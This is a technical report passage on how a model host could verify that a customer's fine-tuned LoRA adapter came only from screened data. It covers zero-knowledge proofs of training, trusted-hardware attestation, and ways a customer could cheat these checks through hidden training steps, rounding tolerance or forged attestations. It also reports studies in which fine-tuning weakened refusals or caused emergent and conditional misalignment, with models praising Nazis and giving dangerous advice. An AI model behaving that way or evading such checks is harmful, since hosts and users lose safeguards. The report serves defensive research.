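Early systems such as VeriML proved only randomly chosen training iterations. In 2023, Garg and colleagues published a proof of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. It introduced a proof designed for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and combined proofs across layers and steps instead of proving them in order.

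Kaizen (2024) folded the proofs of successive training steps together. Proving each step took about 15 minutes for VGG-11, an image classifier that is tiny compared with language models.

LoRA made it more realistic to prove the training of a language model, because only the adapter changes. *VeriLoRA* (Liao et al., 2026) proved LoRA steps for six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on a single A100 GPU. Proving took 122 to 249 seconds per step, not counting the 156 to 554 seconds spent making the commitments.

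Their system also proves a simplified form of fine-tuning. It trains adapters for only one of the matrices in each layer and uses plain gradient descent, whereas most customers use an optimizer that keeps running averages.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* covers AdamW, a common optimizer of that kind, and claims 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step at 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues list its model sizes as unreported, so it is unclear whether it is faster than VeriLoRA or just proves a smaller computation. They ran six other provers but not this one, and nobody appears to have independently confirmed its figures.

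### How reliable the VeriLoRA figures are

Xia and colleagues did run VeriLoRA. At 2,048 tokens, a step took 253 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights and 327 seconds for one with 13 billion. Wang co-wrote both works, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

The survey quotes a slowdown of about 1,000 times compared with ordinary training, but its own measurements for the smaller model give 5,000 to 11,100 times. The higher figure is hard to believe because it implies that an ordinary training step takes 0.023 seconds. A forward pass of such a model over 2,048 tokens takes about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ multiply-add operations, and an A100 can do at most about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ per second at half precision, so the forward pass alone should take at least 0.09 seconds. If the backward pass takes about as long, the slowdown is at most about 1,400 times, close to the quoted figure.

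Another oddity is that VeriLoRA supposedly proves the forward and backward passes of the whole model in about four minutes. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on a model of the same size, proving the forward pass alone took 47.8 seconds for one layer, or about 25 minutes for all 32. The programs and servers differ, which may explain the gap. Both oddities would also disappear if the VeriLoRA timings covered only one layer, although both works describe them as timings of a full step. A full step would then take up to 32 times as long. Someone should run the public code to check before a host relies on these numbers.

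### Proving the running example

Liao and colleagues measured proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step, with one example in each batch. The running example has 6,250 steps with eight examples in each batch, so the customer has to prove the processing of 50,000 examples. At the same rate, this would take 71 to 144 days on one GPU, not counting the commitments.

Xia and colleagues' measurements show how much the length of the examples matters. Taking their published times for the 7-billion-weight model at face value, one GPU would need:

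| Tokens per example | Proving one example | Proving all 50,000 | Checking one proof | Checking all 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 s | 22 days | 11.6 s | 7 days |
| 512 | 76 s | 44 days | 17.7 s | 10 days |
| 2,048 | 253 s | 146 days | 39.7 s | 23 days |

A prover that handled all eight examples of a batch together could open the fixed base weights once instead of eight times. That would save about a quarter of the time at 64 tokens but only 4% at 2,048.

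The customer could shorten the wait by proving different steps on different GPUs, since each proof needs only the commitments from just before and after its step. With 146 GPUs, the longest case would take about a day. The customer would first have to run the whole training in fixed-point arithmetic to compute the intermediate adapters.

Checking every proof separately would take a host far more work than training the adapter itself (see the last two columns of the table). Ordinary training on 50,000 examples of 2,048 tokens takes a few hours on such a GPU. Even at the 2.2 seconds per proof that Liao and colleagues report for a 7-billion-weight model, the checking would take 31 hours. Proofs of training therefore help a host only if the customer folds them, so the 200-millisecond verification time in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* matters more to the host than the proving times do. At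 that system's claimed rate, proving the running example would take 1.2 to 2.3 days if a step covers eight examples, or 10 to 18 days if it covers one.

A host could also ask for proofs of only some steps, chosen at random. At the 17% rate worked out for replays, the proofs would still take 25 days at 2,048 tokens, and a cheating customer would again do best to hide all the harmful training in one record.

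### FlashProve and the prospects for faster proofs

Proofs of inference now take much less compute than they used to. In November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and outside collaborators released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. The test model has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

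FlashProve benefits from weights that never change. The prover commits to them once, in about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. LoRA shares part of this advantage because the base weights stay fixed, but a proof of training also has to cover the backward pass and an adapter that changes at every step. Even if proving a training run took only 72 times as long as the run itself, a five-hour run would take 15 days to prove on one GPU.

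*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) addresses the pre-training of the largest models. The trainer would commit to a training specification in advance and to intermediate results during the run, while someone observed the network traffic between the machines. A zkVM would then prove that these records agree. The proofs would cover the start of the run, its steps, and rules that must hold throughout.

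Xia and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips, and would slow the training itself by less than 10%. The design could observe the traffic through a physical tap or a network card that can attest to its own software.

This design would help less with fine-tuning an adapter, because a job that fits on one GPU sends no training traffic between machines to observe. A host would benefit more from the plan to prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU actually performed, if that plan works.

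The proposal lists 13 open problems, and its supporters are cautious about them. One co-author, requesting research funding on the site Manifund, writes in *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* that the most likely failure is finding only robust protocols that cost too much or affordable ones that attackers can beat. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, treats such proofs as a tentative "plan B". Its plan A is to rerun randomly chosen computations on isolated machines.

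### A proof about the loss is not a proof about the data

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid the expense of proving the training steps. The name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but what they prove is how well the finished model performs:

1. The auditor chooses an objective, such as the loss on a piece of text, and a range of acceptable values.
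2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts, which the trainer could not have known when committing.
4. The trainer proves what value the committed weights reach on those texts.

The computation required does not depend on how long the training took. At 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second. These timings are for the model's main operations, measured separately, not for a complete proof.

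Liang and colleagues say that they prove a different statement from Garg and colleagues, who proved that a committed model came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. The difference is decisive for a host, because a customer could truthfully prove the loss of the adapter with the 25 undeclared steps. That adapter has learned the 50,000 declared examples about as well as one trained without those steps, so it should reach nearly the same loss on similar texts.

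The auditor can choose a safety-related objective, such as the loss on examples of refusals. The check then becomes a behavioral test, which a host that has the weights can run without any proof. The method is useful to an auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights, but it can't replace a proof of the fine-tuning steps for establishing an upload's provenance.

### Tying the proof to the screened data

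A valid proof may not show that the customer trained on the screened dataset, because it covers whatever data the customer committed to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance that a program ran correctly on its input from assurance about where the input came from. VeriLoRA provides only the first, because the trainer picks each batch and no proof ties the batch to a dataset that the verifier knows.

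The host can close this gap without more cryptography because it already has the dataset. Liang and colleagues make the auditor's test texts a public input to the proof, and the auditor evaluates them at the random points itself. A host could do the same with the training examples. It would convert the screened text to tokens, fix the order of the batches, and check each step against its own copy. With folded proofs, it would compute a commitment to the tokens and require the final proof to refer to it.

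Customers normally train in floating point, whose precision varies with the size of the number, while VeriLoRA and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* prove a fixed-point version of the training. If a customer trained normally and then proved a fixed-point imitation of the run, accumulated rounding errors would make the two adapters differ. A host that accepted them as close enough would again have to choose a tolerance, and undeclared data could change the weights by less than that tolerance.

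The host is safer accepting only the fixed-point adapter that the proof covers. It would check the adapter against the final commitment, convert it to floating point itself, and serve the result. Rounding in this conversion is harmless because the customer can't influence it. The host also has to make the fixed-point copy of the base model, because otherwise the customer could hide changes in the rounding of billions of weights.

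Under this rule, the customer must accept any effect the approximations have on the model's quality. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3%. It isn't clear whether the increase would be similar for other models.

Fixed-point arithmetic would also let a host check the training without a proof, by rerunning it. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so the rerun would produce a bit-for-bit identical adapter. Whether this is practical depends on how fast the host could rerun the training. Recomputing the training step in the proof's arithmetic takes VeriLoRA's prover about 40 seconds per example at 2,048 tokens, which is as long as checking the proof takes. Code written only for rerunning might be much faster, but Xia and colleagues list finding number formats that suit both GPUs and proofs as an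 open problem.

A host also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. Xia and colleagues found that in the zkLLM code they modified, the proof was not tied to the weights' values, so a proof still passed after they changed some weights. FlashProve's developers tried to prevent such errors by stating and proving the protocol's security in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. But Help Net Security reports that the developers don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol.

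## Training inside attested trusted hardware

Proving every training step is slow because the proof has to account for all the arithmetic. A customer who trains inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can send an attestation instead of a proof. The host then trusts the hardware to run programs faithfully and checks only that the customer ran the right program on the right files.

### One attested fine-tuning job

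The training job needs a processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, such as one with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that other software on the physical machine cannot read or alter it. The job also needs a GPU with a confidential mode, such as NVIDIA's H100. The GPU and the virtual machine exchange keys before the job starts and encrypt everything they send each other.

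Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system of this kind for large language models. In the running example, a fine-tuning job would go like this:

1. The host screens the 50,000 declared examples and records the dataset's hash. It also publishes a disk image that contains the approved training program and every library the program needs.
2. The customer starts a confidential virtual machine from that image. The processor hashes the image before launch, so a customer who changes one line of the program gets a different hash.
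3. The program obtains a signed report from the GPU, which lists its firmware and settings and shows that confidential mode is on.
4. The program loads the base model, the settings and the dataset into protected memory, hashes them there, and trains the adapter.
5. The program hashes the adapter and passes all the hashes to the processor, which adds the hash of the image. A separate protected component, the quoting enclave, checks that nobody has altered the list and signs it. The signed list is the attestation.
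6. The customer sends the host the adapter and the attestation. The host checks the signatures against the manufacturers' keys and compares every hash with its own records.

The program has to hash the copies in protected memory because the customer controls the disk and could swap a file between hashing and training.

In PAL\*M, a fine-tuning attestation has these entries:

| Entry | What the host compares it with | What a mismatch would reveal |
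|---|---|---|
| Hash of the disk image | The image the host published | A modified training program |
| Hash of the starting model | The host's copy of the base model | A different starting point |
| Hash of the tokenizer | The tokenizer published with the base model | A tokenizer that turns harmless text into other tokens |
| Hash of the settings | Settings the host allows | For example, a negative learning rate, which reverses every update |
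| Type of operation | Fine-tuning | Some other change to the weights, such as pruning |
| Hash of a starting adapter (optional) | Nothing; the entry should be absent | Training that continued from an earlier adapter |
| Hash of the dataset (optional) | The hash from screening | Training on another file |
| GPU report (optional) | NVIDIA's reference values | A GPU outside confidential mode |
| Hash of the result | The uploaded adapter | A swapped file |

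Three entries are optional because the format also covers quantization, which may not need a dataset. A host that wants provenance has to reject any fine-tuning attestation that is missing the dataset hash or the GPU report.

The host infers from the hash of the image that nothing else influenced the adapter, since no entry records this directly. It can do so because it has read the approved program and knows that the program trains only on the declared dataset. To add the 25 undeclared steps, the customer would have to change the program, change the dataset or continue training after the program finished, any of which would change a hash. The attestation therefore covers all five links of the provenance claim, although data that passes screening can still do harm.

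The host also doesn't need the tolerance that a replay requires, because nobody repeats the run. The uploaded adapter's hash must match the attested hash exactly.

Anyone can check an attestation's signatures later, so the original trainer of a downloaded adapter could publish the attestation with the weights. Attestations can also be chained. If a customer fine-tunes and then quantizes a model inside a TEE, the output hash in the fine-tuning attestation should match the input hash in the quantization attestation. A host could then accept the quantized upload without asking for the original weights.

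PAL\*M builds on Laminator, a 2024 system by three of the same researchers. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, Laminator kept all computation inside an Intel SGX enclave, a small protected area in the processor. That works for simple classifiers, but language models need a GPU, which the enclave doesn't cover. Atlas doesn't cover GPUs either.

### Reading data from an untrusted disk

If the dataset fits in memory, the program can load and hash it once, then train on that copy. Common training libraries instead leave the data on disk by default and fetch records in random order as needed. A customer who controls the disk could supply the screened records during hashing and different ones during training.

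PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record when the program reads it. An ordinary running hash would depend on the order of reading, so Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order:

$$\mathrm{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b} h(b)^{M_b}$$

Here $h(b)$ is a number computed from record $b$, $M_b$ is how often the record occurs, and the software keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

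Suppose the prime is 101 and three records hash to 5, 7 and 11. Their product, 385, leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by 101. The order in which the program reads the records doesn't change this. The program hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so if it requests the third record and the disk returns the second, it hashes the second record's text with the number 3. That might give 20 instead of 11, and the remainder would be 94 instead of 82. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it infeasible to find substitutes that give the right remainder.

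The method takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, or two minutes for the running example. The host needs about the same time to compute the multiset hash of the screened dataset, because it can't compare a multiset hash with an ordinary SHA-256 hash. The method assumes the program reads every record exactly once. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for jobs that read only part of a dataset.

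A host can avoid these complications for most fine-tuning jobs by requiring the program to load the dataset into memory. In the PAL\*M experiments, a dataset of about 52,000 examples took up less than 90 MB.

### What the formal verification covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. The user describes each party's messages and states what should always be true. Tamarin analyzes every possible sequence of events, including those in which an attacker reads, replaces or invents messages, and either finds a counterexample or proves none exists.

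The researchers proved that the signing keys stay secret, that an accepted attestation names an image the machine launched, and that the quoting enclave signed the attestation after checking the processor's report. They also proved that the inputs entered protected memory and that the output came from running the stated operation on them. The four proofs, which cover datasets in memory and on disk with public and private outputs, took less than three minutes in total.

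The result depends on the model's assumptions. Tamarin treats hashes and signatures as unbreakable, and the researchers assumed that the processor and GPU work as their makers intend. They also assumed one property of the multiset hash, which they justified by hand.

The formal model's most important simplification for a host is that it treats the training program as a function of its declared inputs, so it leaves out the possibility that the real program reads another file. The proof therefore shows that a customer can't lie about which program ran, but the host has to read the program to check that it uses only the declared inputs. The proof also doesn't cover errors in the prototype's Python code.

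### Results on three language models

The fine-tuning experiments closely resemble the running example. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for three models on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses, using one H100 with 94 GB of memory. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. The added time is a percentage of the total, attestation included:

| Model | Training time without attestation | Added time, dataset in memory | Added time, dataset on disk |
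|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 268 minutes | 0.19% | 1.40% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 325 minutes | 0.10% | 2.09% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 170 minutes | 0.17% | 2.27% |

The 2.27% may be a mistake, since the times reported for that experiment imply about 1.4%. Either way, attestation adds a few minutes at most to a job of several hours. Proving the same job in zero knowledge would take days or months on one GPU.

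Hashing accounts for most of the added time, and producing the signatures takes about one second. Hashing a record from disk takes nearly the same time whatever the program does with the record, so the relative slowdown is largest for operations that take little compute. Preprocessing text on disk took 60% longer with attestation, while quantizing Llama-3.1-8B took 5% longer.

### The cost of confidential mode

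These percentages don't include the slowdown from confidential mode, because the comparison runs already used it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured that slowdown by running the same jobs with the mode on and off, using a server with eight B200 GPUs, a newer model than the H100. Confidential mode slowed training across all eight GPUs by 10% to 13%, entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they sent each other. It barely affected the arithmetic inside a GPU.

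Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU tests covered only inference. Confidential mode slowed it by under 1% with well-tuned software and by 35% to 39% with one widely used program in its standard form. Much of the difference came from how often the processor gave the GPU a new task, since each handoff took about 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.5.

This allows a rough estimate for training. The PAL\*M measurements imply that a batch of eight examples takes about 2.5 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B. If the processor gives the GPU 10,000 tasks per batch, which is a guess, confidential mode adds about 0.12 seconds, or 5%. The H100 may also behave differently from the B200.

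The slowdown can be much larger if the job doesn't fit in the GPU's memory. *PipeLLM* (2024), which reports the only direct measurements of LoRA training here, found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.0% for a model with 13 billion weights and by 36.2% for one with 30 billion. The experimenters chose batches large enough to force data in and out of the GPU, and the processor had to encrypt all of it. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, saw a similar effect when they repeatedly swapped whole models in and out during inference. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode.

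An adapter for a model with 8 billion weights should fit comfortably on an H100, so I expect an overhead closer to 5% than to 36%. However, none of these studies measured that case directly, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent test of ordinary LoRA training would be useful.

### Older GPUs without a confidential mode

Many customers train on GPUs that have no confidential mode, such as the A100 or RTX 4090. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) combines such a GPU with a TEE on the CPU to certify differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model. The method adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate, so a company might be tempted to leave the noise out.

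The TEE keeps the current weights, fixes the order of the data, adds the noise and makes every update. The GPU only computes gradients. After the GPU submits a gradient, the TEE secretly decides whether to recompute it. Training this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on a GPU, while training entirely inside the processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

A host could adapt this design by also requiring a hash of the screened dataset, which the certificate for differential privacy doesn't need. The customer would then have to disguise undeclared training as false gradients. Because the TEE limits the length of every gradient, the customer couldn't combine all 25 undeclared steps into one large step, which was the best way to cheat Training Witnesses. If the TEE rechecks 10% of steps and detects every false gradient among them, it has a 93% chance of catching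 a customer who submits 25 false gradients.

The processor and the GPU round differently, so the TEE still needs a tolerance. A customer could exploit this by staying just inside the tolerance at every step. To limit this, Ge and colleagues have the TEE add up the small differences it finds and stop the run when the total exceeds a limit. For their GPT-2 experiments, they calculate with 95% probability that the deviations hidden this way over a whole run are equivalent to at most about 9.5 fully false steps. That could still be over a third of the undeclared training in the running example.

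The researchers also decided to tolerate up to about 50 fully false steps, or 0.33% to 0.89% of their language-model runs, because cheating at that rate barely improved the model's accuracy. A host can't rely on this reasoning, because the 25 undeclared steps are 0.4% of the run and the customer wants the model to comply with harmful requests, which doesn't require better accuracy.

### When the customer checks the host

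When a customer pays a company to fine-tune a proprietary model, the customer never sees the weights and can't tell whether the company used the right data or planted a backdoor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTUNE for this situation.

The company trains on ordinary GPUs and divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. It saves the values that pass between blocks and sends hashes of them to the customer. After training, the customer chooses some blocks, and the company's trusted execution environment (TEE) recomputes them. The TEE loads only one block at a time, so it can check a model too large for its memory. The customer learns the result without seeing the weights.

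Jin and colleagues report that recording added 11% to 36% to the training time of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, it also used 131 to 201 GB of storage per 2,048 examples. At that rate, recording a run that fine-tunes all the weights on 50,000 examples would take 3.2 to 4.9 TB.

Undeclared data has to enter through the first layers, so a customer worried about poisoned data should check the blocks there. In their analysis, if 10% of the examples are poisoned, checking a tenth of those blocks catches the company 97.8% of the time, while checking a fifth of all blocks at random catches it only 35.9% of the time. But a company that edits the weights directly doesn't have to touch the input blocks. If it changes 10% of the weights within one group of steps, checking half of all blocks catches it only half the time.

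Jin and colleagues also found that successful backdoors needed weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error of a recomputed block, so a replay check on customers could use a tolerance strict enough to catch changes of that size. However, they compared the whole change with the error of one block, and a cheating customer could spread the change over many blocks to stay within the tolerance on each.

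### Manufacturers, keys and programs

A host that relies on an attestation has to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to build chips that isolate programs properly and to certify keys only for genuine chips. Researchers have repeatedly found side channels in these chips, which are ways to infer secrets from timing or power use. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave side channels to other defenses. A leak of the training data wouldn't matter to the host, which has already screened that data, but a leak of the signing key would let an attacker forge attestations.

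As with the logs in Training Witnesses, anyone with a signing key can attest to a training run that never took place. The manufacturer can revoke the key once somebody notices, but a careful forger gives nobody a reason to check. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this weakness because a customer who knows every secret on their own machine still cannot prove a false statement.

The approved program needs as much care as the hardware. If the customer can log in to the virtual machine while it runs, or the program can download a library that isn't in the image, the image's hash no longer determines what the machine does. Settings can also carry training data, because many fine-tuning programs let the user add a fixed instruction to every example. A customer could write harmful text there after the host has screened the dataset. The host should therefore receive the settings themselves, not just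 their hash, and allow only values it has checked.

### Who holds the machine

Research published in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation. University researchers put an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory to observe or alter encrypted traffic. In one of these attacks, TEE.fail, they recovered signing keys from Intel's system and forged attestations that passed verification. They also showed that this undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, because it relies on the processor's TEE. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks.

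Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, including tampering with the memory connection and swapping GPUs. Their attacker controls all the software outside the protected area. That is a reasonable model of a hacker who has broken into a cloud company's servers, but a customer who owns the server can also open it up and spend months attacking the hardware. Once such a customer has a working key, forging an attestation takes almost no effort, whatever data the adapter was really trained on. The customer could also sell false attestations to others.

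Attestation is much more convincing if the customer rents the machine from an established cloud company. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both offer confidential GPUs. The customer then controls the software but has no physical access to the hardware, and the cloud company has little reason to help a customer deceive a host. The remaining physical risk comes mainly from the company's own staff.

The host still has to confirm that the job ran in that company's data center. An attestation identifies a genuine chip but doesn't by itself show where the chip is. A customer could rent a cloud machine as cover and sign the attestation with a key taken from a server at home. To rule this out, the host needs either a list of the cloud company's chips or a separate signed statement from the company that the job ran on one of them. The host also needs its own list of acceptable cloud companies, since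 a dishonest customer could set up a fake cloud company.

### Several machines and custom training code

PAL\*M assumes that the model fits in the memory of one GPU. For a job spread over several machines, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest to its share of the data, and the verifier could combine their multiset hashes into one hash for the whole dataset. They leave the details to future work, including what happens if an attacker controls one of the machines.

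Training across several machines is harder to protect because they exchange gradients at every step. A machine outside the protected group could train on harmful data and send its gradients to the others, whose own datasets would still have the right hashes. The host would have to verify every machine and ensure that they accept gradients only from each other. NVIDIA's confidential mode already encrypts the connections between GPUs within one server, as in the eight-GPU tests by Asad and Grunseid, but those tests did not cover transfers between servers. A single server is enough for an adapter that one GPU can train, but not for many jobs that retrain all the weights of a large model.

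Custom training code affects more customers. A new loss function or even a library update changes the hash of the image, so the host has to review the new version before accepting attestations from it. Chantasantitam and colleagues make it easy to attest to new operations by adding scripts that hash each operation's inputs and outputs. But those scripts don't show whether the operation is acceptable, and a host can't review every customer's code as closely as its own. A host would probably approve a few standard programs with a limited range of settings.

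A standard program could still cover some jobs that are hard to replay, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The program can generate the answers inside the TEE after the host has screened the prompts. The host would also approve whatever assigns the scores, because a scoring model that rewards harmful answers could undo the base model's safety training even if the dataset contains no harmful examples.

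## Why a proven dataset does not prove safe behavior

Suppose the host fully accepts the customer's proof. The adapter came from the stated base model and the 50,000 declared examples, and nobody slipped in 25 extra steps. The host still has to decide whether the adapter will behave safely, and that takes a longer argument:

1. The adapter came from dataset $D$ and from no other data.
2. $D$ passed the host's screening.
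3. Training on data that pass screening produces a safe model.
4. Therefore, the adapter is safe.

A model is safe if three premises are true: its weights came from the declared dataset, the dataset contains nothing harmful, and a model trained on harmless data behaves safely. Replays, signed logs, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware can establish only the first. The second depends on the host's filter. The third is a claim about how models learn, and experiments since 2023 have repeatedly found exceptions to it.

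### What a filter misses

The host runs the screening itself, so it knows that $D$ passed, but passing only means that the filter found nothing. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails with ten examples, also ran 100 openly harmful training examples through the moderation tools of the time. OpenAI's tool flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 6 requests and 27 answers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted all 100 examples. GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst score when given the usage policies and asked to grade each example. A host that screens with a strong language model should therefore catch most openly harmful data.

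Even a good filter can miss enough harmful examples to compromise a model's safety. Suppose $D$ contains 200 harmful examples and the filter catches 95% of them. Azure's rejection notices identify the offending lines, so an honest customer can delete the 190 flagged examples and resubmit the file. The file now passes with ten harmful examples in it. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety, although those ten made up the whole dataset.

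A dishonest customer can also deliberately build a dataset that looks harmless but weakens a model's safety training, as Wang, Hu and colleagues showed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026).

### Ordinary data can weaken refusals

A perfect filter would settle the second premise but not the third. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers. They gave it 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it from 0.3% to 16.1%.

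Three years later, Guo, Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) and compared LoRA with training all the weights. They used Alpaca again, for five epochs. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Complied before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU after 5,000 examples |
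|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

The LoRA results are more worrying for a host than the alarming figures for training all the weights, because training all the weights left some models barely usable. Llama's MMLU score was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and few customers would upload such a model. With a LoRA adapter trained on 5,000 examples, Llama kept nearly all of its knowledge but complied with almost half of the harmful requests. The running example would process twice as many examples as that run. Qwen lost much less of its caution with its adapter, so the outcome depends heavily on the base model.

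Guo and colleagues traced the change to the final layers. Copying the last layer's internal values from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. *DataShield* (2026) similarly reports that after fine-tuning on harmless data, models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but were more inclined to comply. Ordinary training examples show the model answering and almost never refusing, which may be enough to cause this shift.

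It is unclear how common the problem is. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary harmless data reduced safety only modestly in their experiments. They also found that a moderation filter flagged some examples in datasets that earlier researchers had called benign, so strict screening might remove part of the effect. It probably wouldn't remove all of it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in two models, though less than harmful data did. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, so a filter would probably find little to remove.

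Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models lose their refusals as easily. But customers still fine-tune models of this size, and a host can't assume that screened data will leave a model's refusals intact. Even a perfect proof gives the host only the equivalent of Microsoft's check of the training file, without the test that Microsoft also runs on the finished model.

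### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Some datasets do more than weaken refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A file of insecure code could well pass Azure's filters, because it falls outside the four categories they cover.

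The effect is real but far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original study found misaligned answers to 20% of prompts on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They trained each model with LoRA on 5,400 examples of insecure code, then compared its completions of 240 unfinished sentences with those of a copy trained on secure code.

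Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs. Another three did in one of the two. Consistent misalignment appeared only above 200 billion weights, so insecure code would probably not have this effect on the 8-billion-weight model in the running example. The risk is greater for a host that accepts much larger models.

Other subjects may be riskier than code. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models that differed in what their pretraining data contained about AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, on risky financial advice, and on reckless advice about extreme sports. To catch such data, a filter would have to detect bad advice, not just forbidden topics.

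A more skeptical paper, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), reports that narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment, but that the behavior depended on seemingly minor features of the data. A few good examples appeared to correct the misaligned models almost at once, but this effect turned out to come largely from the length of the responses. These findings make accidental misalignment seem less likely, but they don't help a host predict how a model will behave, because two files with much the same content might produce different behavior.

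Mixing can also hide the effect from tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a blend of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the model was told to put its answer into a template that resembled code, the figure was 22.3%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2%. Even with only 5% insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers when prompts resembled the training data. A filter that recognized insecure code would have many examples to find at that level (2,500 in a dataset of 50,000), but one that didn't could pass the whole file.

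### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A knowledgeable reviewer can at least spot insecure code. In another experiment from 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the second copy named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

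A reviewer who read every line of that dataset would see only numbers. One proposed explanation is that the weights link unrelated pieces of text, so training a model to prefer certain numbers also slightly raises its preference for certain words. This would work best when both models start from the same weights, and the evidence does come mostly from pairs of the same model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights named wolves as its favorite animal 8.9% of the time. After LoRA training on 10,000 lists from a copy that favored wolves, the figure was 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, then fell at higher ranks. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start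 of a conversation) differed between training and testing. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

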